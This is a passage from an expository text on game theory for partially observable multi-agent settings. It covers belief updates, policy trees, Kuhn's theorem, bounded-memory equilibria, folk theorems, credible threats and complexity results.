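b′(s′) ∝ Σₛ b(s) P(s′, o | s, a),

where ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. The agent can therefore update its belief from the old one and discard the history. Nothing is lost, because everything that happens from now on depends on the current state and on future actions, and the belief contains all that the history reveals about the state. Garrido-Merchán traces this result to work by Karl Åström in 1965. It turns a POMDP into an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are beliefs, although there are infinitely many of them.

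The formula contains the agent's action but not its policy, because the agent knows which action it took and doesn't need to know how likely that action was.

### Beliefs about the other player

With a second agent, the joint action in the formula includes a move that the first agent may not see. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's two-player tiger game, the tiger is placed behind a random door whenever either agent opens one. Suppose the first agent has heard two growls from the left and can't tell whether the other agent opened a door in between. If the other agent certainly listened, the first agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is still 0.97. If the other agent certainly opened a door, the first growl gives no information about where the tiger is now, and the belief is 0.85. If the other agent opens a door one time in five, the belief is about 0.95. The same history therefore gives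 different beliefs depending on how the other agent behaves, and those beliefs can call for different actions.

The other agent's policy can even reverse the meaning of an observation. Let a hidden state be H or L with equal probability. Player 1 sees it and may send a signal to player 2. Under one policy, player 1 sends the signal with probability 0.8 in state H and 0.2 in state L. Under another, these probabilities are the other way round. When the signal arrives, player 2's belief in H should be

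0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

under the first policy and 0.2 under the second. If player 2 gives the first policy probability q, its belief in H is 0.2 + 0.6q. At q = 0.5 this is 0.5, so the signal is useless to player 2, even though player 1 is using it in a perfectly systematic way.

If player 2 does know player 1's policy, a larger kind of belief still works. It has to cover both the state and player 1's history, because that history determines what player 1 will do next. Write i for the player holding the belief and j for the other. The update is

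b′(s′, hⱼaⱼoⱼ) ∝ Σₛ b(s, hⱼ) πⱼ(aⱼ | hⱼ) P(s′, oᵢ, oⱼ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ),

where hⱼaⱼoⱼ is player j's history extended by one action and one observation. The policy πⱼ now appears in the formula, so player i cannot calculate the belief without knowing or assuming it. The belief also covers more possibilities at every step. In the noisy Bach or Stravinsky game, the other player has 64 possible histories after three steps and more than a million after ten. Knowing the policy can reduce this number sharply. If player 2 only copies its last signal, player 1 needs to know only what that signal was, and after playing B it can be 90 per cent sure that player 2 saw B.

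If a player is wrong about the other player's policy, the other player can exploit the mistake. Suppose player 2 expects the first signalling policy, but player 1 has switched to the second. After the signal, player 2 assigns H a probability of 0.8, when the correct probability is 0.2. Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, show that the best policy for a player that has deviated in this way may depend on both probabilities. The player uses the correct one to judge the situation and the mistaken one to predict what the other player will do. They also point out that teams with a common payoff can avoid the problem by agreeing on all their policies in advance.

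### Beliefs about beliefs

Principals who deploy their agents separately have not agreed on the agents' policies. Player 2 could try to infer player 1's policy from player 1's goal. But if player 1 wants its signal understood, it should use the policy it thinks player 2 expects. Player 2 then needs a belief about what player 1 thinks player 2 expects, and these beliefs about beliefs continue with no natural end.

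Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP describes the game from one agent's point of view and includes a model of the other agent in the hidden state. That model may itself contain beliefs about the first agent. The combined belief is again a full substitute for the history, but if the nesting is infinite, an agent can only approximate it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore limit the nesting to a finite number of levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats the other agent's moves as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other agent, and so on. With M candidate models at each level, planning at level l requires solving on the order of Mˡ single-agent problems, so ten models and three levels require about a thousand.

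With the cut-off, an agent at any finite level, however high, can fail to predict a more sophisticated one. An agent that was optimal against every opponent would have to model opponents that were modelling it, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this self-reference to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) finds the same gap in learning methods that account for how other agents learn. These methods often implicitly assume that the other agents don't do the same. The paper's agents predict everything at once, including their own actions. Their predictions become accurate if their hypotheses include the true combination of agents and environment, a condition known as a grain of truth. In the signalling example, player 2 would violate this condition if it considered only the two policies above and player 1 in fact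 sent the signal every time. The paper constructs idealised agents that satisfy the condition while considering every computable world. This proves that consistent mutual prediction is possible in principle, but the construction relies on a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that no real computer has.

### How many plans are there?

If a game has a finite horizon and an agent doesn't randomise, we can draw its policy as a **policy tree**. The root is the first action. Each possible observation has a branch that leads to the next action, and so on until the last step. Bernstein and colleagues draw such trees for two radio nodes that share a channel. At each step, a node either sends a message or waits, then receives a noisy observation of whether there was a collision. Each successful message gives both nodes a reward of 1. Over four steps, when both start with a message to send, the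 nodes get an average total reward of 3.89 with the best pair of trees, out of a possible 4.

A tree for horizon T with |O| observations has 1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|ᵀ⁻¹ places for an action. With |A| actions to choose from at each place, the number of trees is

|A| raised to the power (|O|ᵀ − 1)/(|O| − 1),

provided there are at least two observations. For two actions and two observations, as in the radio game, this gives:

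| Horizon | Actions to fix in each tree | Number of trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 |

We can also calculate each entry from the one before. A tree with one more step consists of a first action and, for each observation, a tree of the previous horizon. We therefore raise the previous entry to the power |O| and multiply by |A|. For example, 2 × 128² = 32,768. The size of a tree grows exponentially with the horizon, and the number of trees grows exponentially with that size. With horizon 5, two players have about 4.6 billion billion possible pairs of trees.

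The noisy Bach or Stravinsky game also has two actions and two observations, but we counted about two million rules for its first three moves, not 128. The larger count includes instructions that an agent never uses, such as what to do after opening with S in a rule that opens with B. Rules that differ only in unused instructions give the same tree, and each of the 128 trees corresponds to 16,384 rules.

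Policy trees are another way to express what one player needs to know about another. Bernstein and colleagues define a player's belief as a probability distribution over the state and the trees that the other players have yet to carry out, so the belief doesn't include the others' histories. The player still needs a way to obtain these probabilities, which may have to cover every possible tree.

### Randomising once or at every step

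Policies in a POSG may randomise after every history. A principal could instead randomise once, before deployment, by drawing a complete deterministic plan at random for the agent to follow. Game theorists call this a **mixed strategy**. A player has **perfect recall** if it never forgets what it has observed or done. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, for such a player, each method can produce the same probabilities over courses of play as the other, whatever the other players do.

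To turn a mixed strategy into a policy, take any history h and keep only the plans that would have chosen the actions recorded in it. Then

πᵢ(a | h) = (probability of the remaining plans that play a next) / (probability of all the remaining plans).

Suppose a principal tosses a coin once to choose between "always B" and "always S". The equivalent policy plays B with probability 0.5 on the first move and then repeats that move forever. Against the copying agent, the coin toss and the equivalent policy are each worth 11.8 to principal 1, the average of 14.4 for "always B" and 9.2 for "always S". An agent that tossed a new coin at every step would earn only 7.

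To match the mixed strategy, the policy needs to remember its own first move. Suppose an agent sees neither its own past moves nor any signal, and plays B with probability p₁ at the first step and p₂ at the second. The mixed strategy plays B twice half the time and S twice the other half, so p₁p₂ and (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) would both have to equal 0.5. This would require p₁ + p₂ = 1, but then p₁p₂ cannot exceed 0.25. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) gives the theorem that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural one. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves that perfect recall is also necessary for this equivalence in games written in a different mathematical form.

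Bernstein and colleagues note that a POSG has perfect recall by construction, because each history lists all of a player's actions and observations. A network that gives action probabilities for each history is a behavioural strategy. Because of perfect recall, one such network can in principle reproduce any random draw from a collection of agents, so a principal doesn't need to train the whole collection.

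Garrido-Merchán points out that perfect recall depends on the agent's architecture. A network that receives only the current observation lacks it, and so does a language model whose context has been truncated. Such an agent might choose its first move at random and later have no record of which move it chose. The principal can prevent this particular loss by making the random choice before deployment and writing the result permanently into the prompt.

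### How much history is enough?

Real agents have limited memory, so we need to know how much they lose by using only recent information. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, warn that without further assumptions, relevant information about the state may lie arbitrarily far back. In the coin game, for example, we can put any number of blank steps between seeing the coin and naming it, and a window of recent observations shorter than that delay will always miss the coin.

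Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, find conditions under which old information does fade. They divide what each player knows into common information, available to everyone, and private information. A finite-window policy uses only the last ℓ additions to each. They measure the error this causes by the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event, and require three errors to shrink towards zero as ℓ grows:

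- f(ℓ) is the error in the belief based on common information when we calculate it from the window alone, starting from an arbitrary guess about everything earlier.
- g(ℓ) is the error in predicting the next piece of common information when we ignore private information from before the window.
- fᵢ(ℓ) is the error in player i's own belief about the state and the others' recent private information.

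Sang and Maheshwari then build a smaller game in which the window of common information serves as the state, and they take a Nash equilibrium of that game. Their theorem limits what any player could gain in the original game by deviating from it, even with a policy that uses the entire history. If no reward is larger than r̄ in absolute value, the gain is at most

ε(ℓ) = [2r̄/(1 − γ)²] × [4f(ℓ) + 4γg(ℓ) + maxᵢ fᵢ(ℓ)].

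In their example, one player's public actions influence a hidden state, and everyone sees the same noisy signal of it. The other players have private local states, which are redrawn at random at every step. In this case g is zero and the other two errors are α^ℓ, so the bound becomes 10r̄α^ℓ/(1 − γ)². Here α is a measure of how strongly the next hidden state depends on the present one, multiplied by the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same signal in two different states.

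For example, suppose the hidden state is either high or low. The next state is high with probability 0.625 if the current state is high and 0.375 if it is low, a difference of 0.25. The signal is right two-thirds of the time, which gives a ratio of 2, so α = 0.5. With γ = 0.8 and rewards between −1 and 1, total payoffs lie between −5 and 5. A window of five steps gives a bound of 7.8, which is almost no guarantee. The bound falls to 0.24 with ten steps and is negligible with twenty.

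If the signal were right 90 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 9 and α would be 2.25. The bound would then grow with the window, and the example's condition would fail. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so old information may still be dispensable when it fails. A better signal should make old information less necessary, and a perfect signal would make it useless. The condition covers worlds in which noise and change make past information less useful. Sang and Maheshwari note that other authors start from observations that reveal a lot about the state.

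A more serious restriction is that Sang and Maheshwari assume that beliefs based on common information don't depend on the players' policies. Nayyar and colleagues introduced this assumption and show that it holds, for example, when players share all their observations and actions after a delay of one step. It fails in general when the delay is longer, and it also fails in the noisy Bach or Stravinsky game, where the players have no common information. If both always play B, the state after the first step is BB, and if both always play S, it is SS, so even a belief based on no observations depends on the policies. The theorem therefore doesn't cover many of the games that principals with undisclosed policies would play.

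Jordan and Kamgarpour study games in which each player has its own state, which the others cannot affect, and players influence one another only through their rewards. They require the distance between two beliefs to shrink to at most 1 − ρ times its previous size whenever both are updated on the same action and observation. With horizon H and rewards between 0 and 1, keeping only the last m steps of history changes a player's value by at most 4H²(1 − ρ)ᵐ⁻¹, and a player can gain at most twice this by deviating. For H = 100, ρ = 0.5 and m = 20, the limit on that gain is about 0.15, in a game where a player can earn up to 100.

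Longer windows reduce this error but take more data to learn from. With two actions and two observations, there are 524,288 possible ten-step windows, and an agent has to learn what follows from each.

### Punishing an old offence

All these conditions concern what the past reveals about the state and about private information. A policy can also respond to past events regardless of what they reveal about either. Suppose an agent in Bach or Stravinsky uses a grim trigger, playing B until a signal shows that the other agent has played S, and then playing S for ever. If that signal comes at step 3 and every later signal shows B, then at step 100 the last fifty signals are the same as if the other agent had never played S. No finite window of recent signals is long enough to follow the rule for ever.

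The limitation is less strict if the window includes the agent's own moves, as it does in Jordan and Kamgarpour's model. The agent can then play S whenever its own last move was S or the last signal showed S. Its moves record that an offence occurred, so a window of two steps is enough, since it holds the last two signals and the agent's move between them. This works only because the agent never plays S except to punish. If the two agents normally took turns, meeting at B for a hundred steps and then at S for a hundred, a window of fifty steps at the end of an S period would look the same whether or not the agent was punishing, so the agent could not tell whether to go back to B.

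*Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (2026) uses a different kind of limited memory. Its players follow an equilibrium for a fixed number of steps and then switch to memoryless strategies, whose choice may depend on what happened during those steps. If this opening phase is long enough, the new strategies form an approximate equilibrium with nearly the same expected payoffs as the original. A player with this kind of memory can punish an offence forever, but only if it happens during the opening phase.

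Sang and Maheshwari's theorem doesn't rule out grim triggers. It shows that every equilibrium in finite-window policies is approximately an equilibrium of the full game, but the full game may have other equilibria that no finite-window policy comes close to. Nayyar and colleagues observe that, in games where everyone sees the state, a player may be using old information only because the other player does. If one agent ignores the distant past, the other loses nothing by ignoring it too, but if one agent punishes old offences, the other has a reason to remember whether it has committed any.

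## What is a Nash equilibrium in this setting, and does one always exist?

A policy profile π* is a Nash equilibrium if no principal gains by changing only its own policy. In symbols, for every player i and every policy πᵢ that its principal could have deployed instead,

Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*),

where π₋ᵢ* stands for the policies of all the other players.

In repeated Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, two agents that always play B are in equilibrium. Principal 2 earns only 5 and would earn 10 if both agents always played S, but it would get 0 if it alone switched to S. Two agents that always play S are also in equilibrium. Two copying agents are not in equilibrium, because principal 1 could raise its value from 7.8 to 14.4 by deploying "always B".

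Stastny and colleagues compare values from the start of the game, so whether a profile is an equilibrium can depend on the initial distribution b₀. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent never sees the state and relies on reports from an adversary, who can misreport it within limits. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always takes its first action is sure of 100, the maximum, from two of the three possible starting states, but may get 0 from the third. An agent that chooses its action by coin toss at every step can expect 50 from any of them. No policy guarantees 100 from the two good states and 50 from the bad one. To earn anything from the bad state, the agent has to try its second action, and an adversary in one of the good states can send the same reports and trick the agent into trying it there.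 The agent's equilibrium policy therefore depends on how likely each starting state is.

### Best responses

To check whether a profile is an equilibrium, we find each agent's best response while holding the other agents' policies fixed. Finding a best response means solving a single-agent POMDP whose hidden state consists of the game's state and the other agents' histories.

Hespanha and Prandini (2001), in *Nash Equilibria in Partial-Information Games on Markov Chains*, find a best response for two players and a finite horizon by working backwards. For each history at the last step, the player picks the action with the highest expected reward. At each earlier step, it picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of continuing. Randomising can't improve on this, because the value of a random choice is an average of the actions' values and so can't exceed the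 highest of them. There is therefore always a deterministic best response.

Suppose player 2 copies in the noisy Bach or Stravinsky game, with γ = 0.8. Its next move depends only on what it saw of player 1's last move, so player 1 needs to remember only that move. After playing B, player 1 expects 3.6 from playing B again, and staying with B forever is worth 3.6/0.2 = 18. After playing S, switching to B is worth 0.4 + 0.8 × 18 = 14.8, and staying with S is worth 9. Player 2 opens with S, so opening with B is worth 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 to player 1, and opening with S is worth 2 + 0.8 × 14.8 = 13.8. "Always B" is therefore the best response to copying among all policies, not only the three in the earlier table. But copying isn't a best response to "always B", because it earns player 2 a total of 3.6, while "always B" would earn it 5.

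### Why agents may have to randomise

Although each player has a deterministic best response to any given policy, Hespanha and Prandini note that there may be no equilibrium in deterministic policies. For example, suppose a guard watches one of two doors while an intruder tries one of them. The guard earns 1 if they choose the same door, and the intruder earns 1 if they choose different doors. Whichever doors they choose, one of them would have done better by switching. The only equilibrium is for each to toss a fair coin, which gives each an expected reward of 0.5.

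Against an opponent who tosses a coin, both doors are equally good, so neither the guard nor the intruder benefits directly from its own coin toss. Each randomises because the other could exploit any other rule.

### An equilibrium always exists in finite games

If the sets of players, states, actions and observations are finite and the game lasts T steps, each player has finitely many deterministic plans, so we can write the game as a finite table. John Nash proved in 1950 that every such table has an equilibrium if players may choose their plans at random. One version of his proof uses a rule that shifts each player's probabilities towards plans that would do better against the others' current probabilities. Because the rule is continuous, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of probabilities unchanged, and with those probabilities no player can do better by switching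 plans.

Hespanha and Prandini prove that every two-player game of the kind they study has a Nash equilibrium in policies. They use Nash's theorem to get an equilibrium in mixed strategies, then Kuhn's theorem to show that some policy can reproduce each player's mixed strategy.

With an infinite horizon there are infinitely many plans, so Nash's theorem doesn't apply directly. Kaplowitz and colleagues get around this by cutting the game off after T steps. The shortened game has an equilibrium, and we can extend its policies to later steps in any way we like. If no reward is larger than R in absolute value, everything after step T is worth at most

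γᵀR + γᵀ⁺¹R + … = γᵀR/(1 − γ)

in either direction. A player who deviates can't gain anything in the first T steps. At most, it can turn the worst possible remainder into the best possible one, so its gain in the full game is no more than

2γᵀR/(1 − γ).

In an **ε-equilibrium**, no player can gain more than ε by deviating. An equilibrium of the game cut off after T steps gives an ε-equilibrium of the full game. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.95, total payoffs lie between −20 and 20, and ε is at most 40 × 0.95ᵀ. This bound is about 3.1 at 50 steps and falls below 0.1 at 117 steps. With γ = 0.99, it takes 757 steps to fall below 0.1.

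To get an exact equilibrium, we let T grow and take a limit. A policy gives a probability for each history and action, and we can number the histories because there are finitely many of each length. We select infinitely many values of T for which the equilibrium probabilities at the first history converge. From these we select infinitely many for which the probabilities at the second history also converge, and we continue through all the histories. The limits form a profile π*.

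Suppose some player could gain d > 0 by deviating from π*. Nearly all of the discounted payoff comes from early steps, where π* and the selected equilibria for large T almost agree, so the same deviation would gain at least d/2 against those equilibria. But the bound above shrinks to zero as T grows, so this is impossible, and π* is an exact equilibrium.

Kaplowitz and colleagues write out the proof for two players with opposed interests, using von Neumann's minimax theorem for the finite games. Replacing that theorem with Nash's extends the proof to any finite number of players and any bounded rewards. The proof shortens the horizon to a finite length but keeps the agents' full memory, so it does not need the conditions on fading information that Sang and Maheshwari require for their finite windows.

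### Infinite sets of actions and observations

The proof of this result doesn't extend to games with infinite sets of states, actions and observations, such as a sensor reading that can be any real number. A player then has infinitely many plans even for a single step, so there is no finite table for Nash's theorem. There are also too many histories to number, so we can't take limits one history at a time. For games that allow such sets, *Approximate Nash Equilibria in Partially Observed Stochastic Games with Mean-Field Interactions* (Saldi, Başar and Raginsky, 2017) calls it "all but impossible" to show that even approximate equilibria exist, however few the players.

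Saldi and colleagues avoid the problem by considering very large populations of identical agents, each with its own state and a noisy observation of it. The other agents affect an agent only through the distribution of their states, and in an infinite population no single agent can change that distribution. Each agent therefore solves a POMDP that takes the distribution as given. In equilibrium, the policy that is optimal for a given distribution must also produce that distribution when every agent uses it. They prove that such a policy exists under conditions that include a bounded, continuous cost function. They also prove that it is an approximate equilibrium when the number of agents is finite but large enough, so the result doesn't cover a game between two companies with one agent each.

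An equilibrium can sometimes be proved to exist in a two-player game even when a player has infinitely many choices. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) study an agent that knows the probabilities in its environment only to within a range, such as a delivery drone that drifts at an unknown rate because of a dented blade. They treat this as a game against "nature", which picks the least favourable probabilities from a set that may be infinite, and prove that an equilibrium exists for every finite horizon.

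The finite result is usually enough for software agents, because an agent that sends and receives messages of limited length has finitely many observations and actions at each step. An infinite set of states does not by itself prevent an equilibrium from existing, because the agent's plans depend only on what it observes and does.

### Why there are so many equilibria

Existence tells a principal little about what will happen, because most repeated games have many equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs:

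| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In any step, a player's payoff is 1 higher if it defects than if it cooperates, whatever the other player does. In the repeated game, both players defecting at every step is an equilibrium for every discount factor, because if the other player will defect whatever happens, cooperating only lowers a player's payoff for that step from −2 to −3.

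Now suppose that the agents see each other's moves perfectly and both use a grim trigger, cooperating until someone defects and then defecting for ever. Continued cooperation is worth −1/(1 − γ) to each player. A player that defects gets 0 once and −2 at every later step, which is worth −2γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good if

−1/(1 − γ) ≥ −2γ/(1 − γ), that is, if γ ≥ 1/2.

The same threat can support unequal arrangements. Suppose player 1 alone defects at every fourth step and both players cooperate otherwise. Player 1 averages −0.75 per step and player 2 averages −1.5, which is still better for player 2 than permanent defection. With γ = 0.8, player 2 is most tempted to defect one step before player 1 does. At that step, player 2's discounted return is −7.7 if it keeps to the arrangement and −8 if it defects, so the arrangement is an equilibrium.

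The **folk theorems** generalise these examples. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) summarises the basic idea, which is that equilibria can support any payoff profile that is feasible and individually rational. A profile is feasible if some mixture of joint actions produces it, and individually rational if it gives each player at least what the others cannot stop it from getting, which is −2 per step here. The usual versions require very patient players, with γ close to 1, and some technical conditions.

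Stastny and colleagues describe such equilibria as norms. A norm specifies how to behave, how to judge from one's history whether someone has deviated, and how to punish a deviation. In Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, "both play B" is a norm whose punishment is to keep playing B, since the deviating player then gets nothing.

The folk theorems are about repeated games, in which the payoff table never changes. In a POSG whose state can change irreversibly, punishment may become impossible. For example, if one company catches the last fish in the lake, the other has nothing left to withhold as punishment.

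### When agents can't see each other's moves clearly

Punishment requires players to be patient enough to care about it and informed enough to know when to use it. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, combine these two requirements in one inequality:

gain from deviating ≤ √[γ/(1 − γ) × detectability × payoff variance].

This inequality holds in every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game with noisy signals, for every rule a player might use to deviate, such as "defect whenever you were going to cooperate". Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the signal probabilities. The inequality uses averages over the whole game, with earlier steps weighted more heavily.

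We can apply it to the Prisoner's Dilemma if each player gets a signal of the other's move that is right with probability q, with independent errors. Let x be the discounted share of steps in which a player cooperates. Defecting in those steps gains x on average, and its detectability is x(2q − 1)²/[q(1 − q)]. The variance of payoffs between −3 and 0 is at most 2.25. Substituting these and simplifying gives

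x ≤ 2.25 × γ/(1 − γ) × (2q − 1)²/[q(1 − q)].

With γ = 0.8 and signals that are right 51 per cent of the time, x is at most 0.014, so there is almost no cooperation in any equilibrium. With γ = 0.999, or with signals that are right 90 per cent of the time, the inequality no longer rules anything out, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky derive it for the most favourable case, in which a neutral mediator sees all the signals and advises the players. Real agents with private signals also have to work out how to coordinate.

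Suppose two agents play grim triggers with γ = 0.8 and private signals that are right 90 per cent of the time. After ten steps of cooperation, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one agent has seen a defection that never happened, so punishments will start by mistake. It is also unclear why an agent should carry them out. If agent 1 sees a defection after the first step, it knows the signal is wrong, because agent 2's policy was to cooperate. There is a 90 per cent chance that agent 2 saw agent 1 cooperate and will go on cooperating. If agent 1 starts to punish, agent 2 will probably notice and defect for ever. Punishing is worth −8.0 to agent 1, while ignoring the signal and restarting the grim trigger is worth −7.4, so two grim triggers are not an equilibrium. But if agents ignored the first signal, either could defect at the first step without being punished.

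This wouldn't happen if both agents saw the same public signal. Both would know that the signal was wrong, but each would also know that the other was about to defect as punishment, so defecting would be the best response.

Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, take equilibria of a game with public signals in which every player strictly prefers its prescribed action, and make the signals slightly private. If behaviour depends only on a fixed number of recent signals, the equilibrium survives when the change is small enough, because the players have almost certainly seen the same recent signals. If an early signal can affect behaviour forever, as with a grim trigger, the equilibrium generally fails however small the change, provided the private signals are varied enough. A player can then see a sequence of signals that makes it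 confident the others are following a different part of the plan.

Agents with short memories are therefore more robust here, but they may have fewer ways to cooperate. Mailath and Morris cite work by Cole and Kocherlakota showing that, in some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, restricting players to symmetric equilibria with bounded memory drastically reduces the payoffs they can reach.

Cooperation under private monitoring is still possible with other policies. In a belief-free equilibrium, each player randomises so that the other is indifferent between some of its actions after every history, so neither needs to work out what the other has seen. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) credits Matsushima (2004) with a folk theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma with private signals whose errors are independent. *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022)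 extends the result to almost all two-player repeated games, if each player's signal can take enough different values. The players don't need to communicate.

Mailath and Morris find some of these constructions implausible, because players must randomise differently after histories that give them no reason to. A principal could program an agent to do this, but doing so would be worthwhile only if the other principal had deployed the matching policy.

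With more than two players, whether a folk theorem holds also depends on who sees whom. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) places players in a network where each sees only its neighbours' moves and can send them messages. A folk theorem holds there if and only if the network stays connected after the removal of any one player. Otherwise, a single player could control all information passing between two parts of the network.

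### Threats that nobody would carry out

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that would hurt the player who carried it out. Suppose company 2 already fishes a lake, and company 1 must decide whether to join it. If company 1 stays away, it gets 0 and company 2 gets 4. If it joins, company 2's agent can either share the lake, which gives each company 2, or strip it of fish, which gives each company -1.

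In one equilibrium, company 1 comes and company 2 shares. In another, company 1 stays away and company 2 deploys an agent that would strip the lake if company 1 came. Company 1 would lose by coming, and company 2 loses nothing by making the threat because its agent never has to act on it. But if company 1 did come, company 2 would do better to share.

Hespanha and Prandini prove that, in a Nash equilibrium, an agent's actions have to be optimal only after histories that occur with positive probability. After any other history, the agent's policy can specify any action. The definition allows this because it compares policies only by their value from the start of the game.

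Reinhard Selten's subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the policies to form an equilibrium from every point where a new game effectively begins. The threat to strip the lake fails this test, but the grim trigger with perfect monitoring passes because, once both agents are defecting permanently, neither can gain by stopping.

When observations are private, there may be no later point at which a new game begins. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) explains that the players don't share knowledge of what has happened, so there is no well-defined "subgame". One alternative, which Benso uses, is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It gives each player a belief after every history, including those that should never occur, and requires the rest of that player's policy to be a best response given that belief. Beliefs must follow from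 the policies by Bayes' rule wherever possible. Every finite POSG with a finite horizon has such an equilibrium.

Noise can make the stricter test unnecessary. Mailath and Morris consider games where every public signal is possible after every joint action, and policies that depend only on those signals. Every sequence of signals then has positive probability, so players may have to carry out any of their threats, and every Nash equilibrium in such policies passes the test.

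A principal can make a threat credible by deploying an agent that will carry it out, but only if the principal can't recall or retrain the agent later. If company 2 deploys an agent that strips the lake, and can't change the agent after company 1 arrives, the agent will strip the lake even if company 2 no longer wants it to. For the threat to work, company 1 must also know about it before choosing its own policy, and in this model neither principal sees what the other has deployed. If company 1 expects company 2 to share, it will send its agent, and both will lose.

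The threat is also a poor choice for company 2 if it has any doubt about what company 1 will do. If company 1 comes with probability p, deploying the threatening agent lowers company 2's expected payoff by 3p compared with deploying one that shares. Company 1 can't see which agent company 2 has deployed, so the threat doesn't lower p.

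## How hard is it to compute or learn an equilibrium?

The existence proof guarantees an equilibrium but gives no practical way to find one. Complexity theorists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the length of its description. A POSG's description consists of its states, actions, observations, and tables of probabilities and rewards. Theorists mostly study yes-or-no questions, so they ask whether any policy is worth at least some threshold K, rather than which policy is best. Finding the best policy is at least as hard, because we could then answer the yes-or-no question by comparing that policy's value with K.

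### The complexity classes

A complexity class is a set of problems that need similar resources to solve. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues use five such classes in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. Let n be the length of a problem's description.

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means time limited by a fixed power of n, such as n³.
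- NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer.
- PSPACE contains those that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take.
- EXP contains those solvable in exponential time, where the limit is 2 raised to a power of n.
- NEXP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The solution itself may be exponentially long.

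Each class includes the ones listed before it. Most theorists believe that P differs from NP and EXP from NEXP, but nobody has proved either. Theorists have proved that P differs from EXP, and therefore from NEXP. A problem is hard for a class if we can efficiently translate every problem in the class into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

### Partners who share a payoff

Bernstein and colleagues consider two agents with a common payoff and a horizon shorter than the number of states. They prove that deciding whether some pair of policies has an expected total reward of at least K is NEXP-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm can decide this for every such game, and if EXP and NEXP differ, no exponential-time algorithm can either. For a single agent, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had shown in 1987 that the same problem is P-complete if the agent sees the state and PSPACE-complete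 if it doesn't.

The problem is in NEXP because a computer can check a proposed pair of policies by calculating their value in exponential time. The policies may be exponentially long, since they cover every history.

The proof that the problem is NEXP-hard turns a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether we can fill a square board with given types of tile when only certain types may lie next to each other. The board's width is written in binary, so twenty digits are enough for a board a million squares wide. In the game, each agent learns the position of one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. The agents lose reward if they name different tiles for the same square, or incompatible tiles for neighbouring squares. Neither knows the other's square, so they can be sure of avoiding a loss only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the whole board.

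The agents learn the positions of the two squares one binary digit at a time and have to repeat them at the end, because storing both squares in the state would require a separate state for every pair. The state keeps only a few randomly chosen digits to check the agents' answers against, and the agents don't know which ones.

Allen (2015) points out in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that the proof would fail if each agent knew both squares, because the agents could then give matching answers without having a tiling. The result holds even when the two agents' observations together always reveal the state, so the difficulty comes from dividing the information between agents that can't pool it.

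Letting agents act on long histories also makes the problem harder. *Competition adds complexity* (Goldsmith and Mundhenk) shows that if each agent responds to its latest observation alone, deciding whether cooperating agents can all expect a positive reward is only NP-complete.

### Opponents

Goldsmith and Mundhenk's main result concerns two teams of equal size. They ask whether the first team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward, whatever policies the second team chooses. When each team has at least two members, this problem is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle, an imaginary device that solves any problem in NP in one step. A computer could guess the first team's policies and then use the oracle to check whether the second team has policies that leave some member of the first team without a positive expected reward.

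A team can fail this test because of opponents who are willing to lower their own reward. Allen therefore asks the weaker question of whether the first team has policies that give it a positive expected reward whenever the second team's expected reward is also positive. This problem is complete for the same class with teams of any size, including two principals with one agent each.

### Infinite horizons and one-shot games

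With an infinite horizon, the threshold question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every game. Allen explains that this is already true of infinite-horizon POMDPs, which are POSGs with one player. According to Garrido-Merchán, finding even an approximately optimal policy is undecidable if the players don't discount future rewards. With discounting, we can approximate the game by a finite one that stops after enough steps, as in the existence proof.

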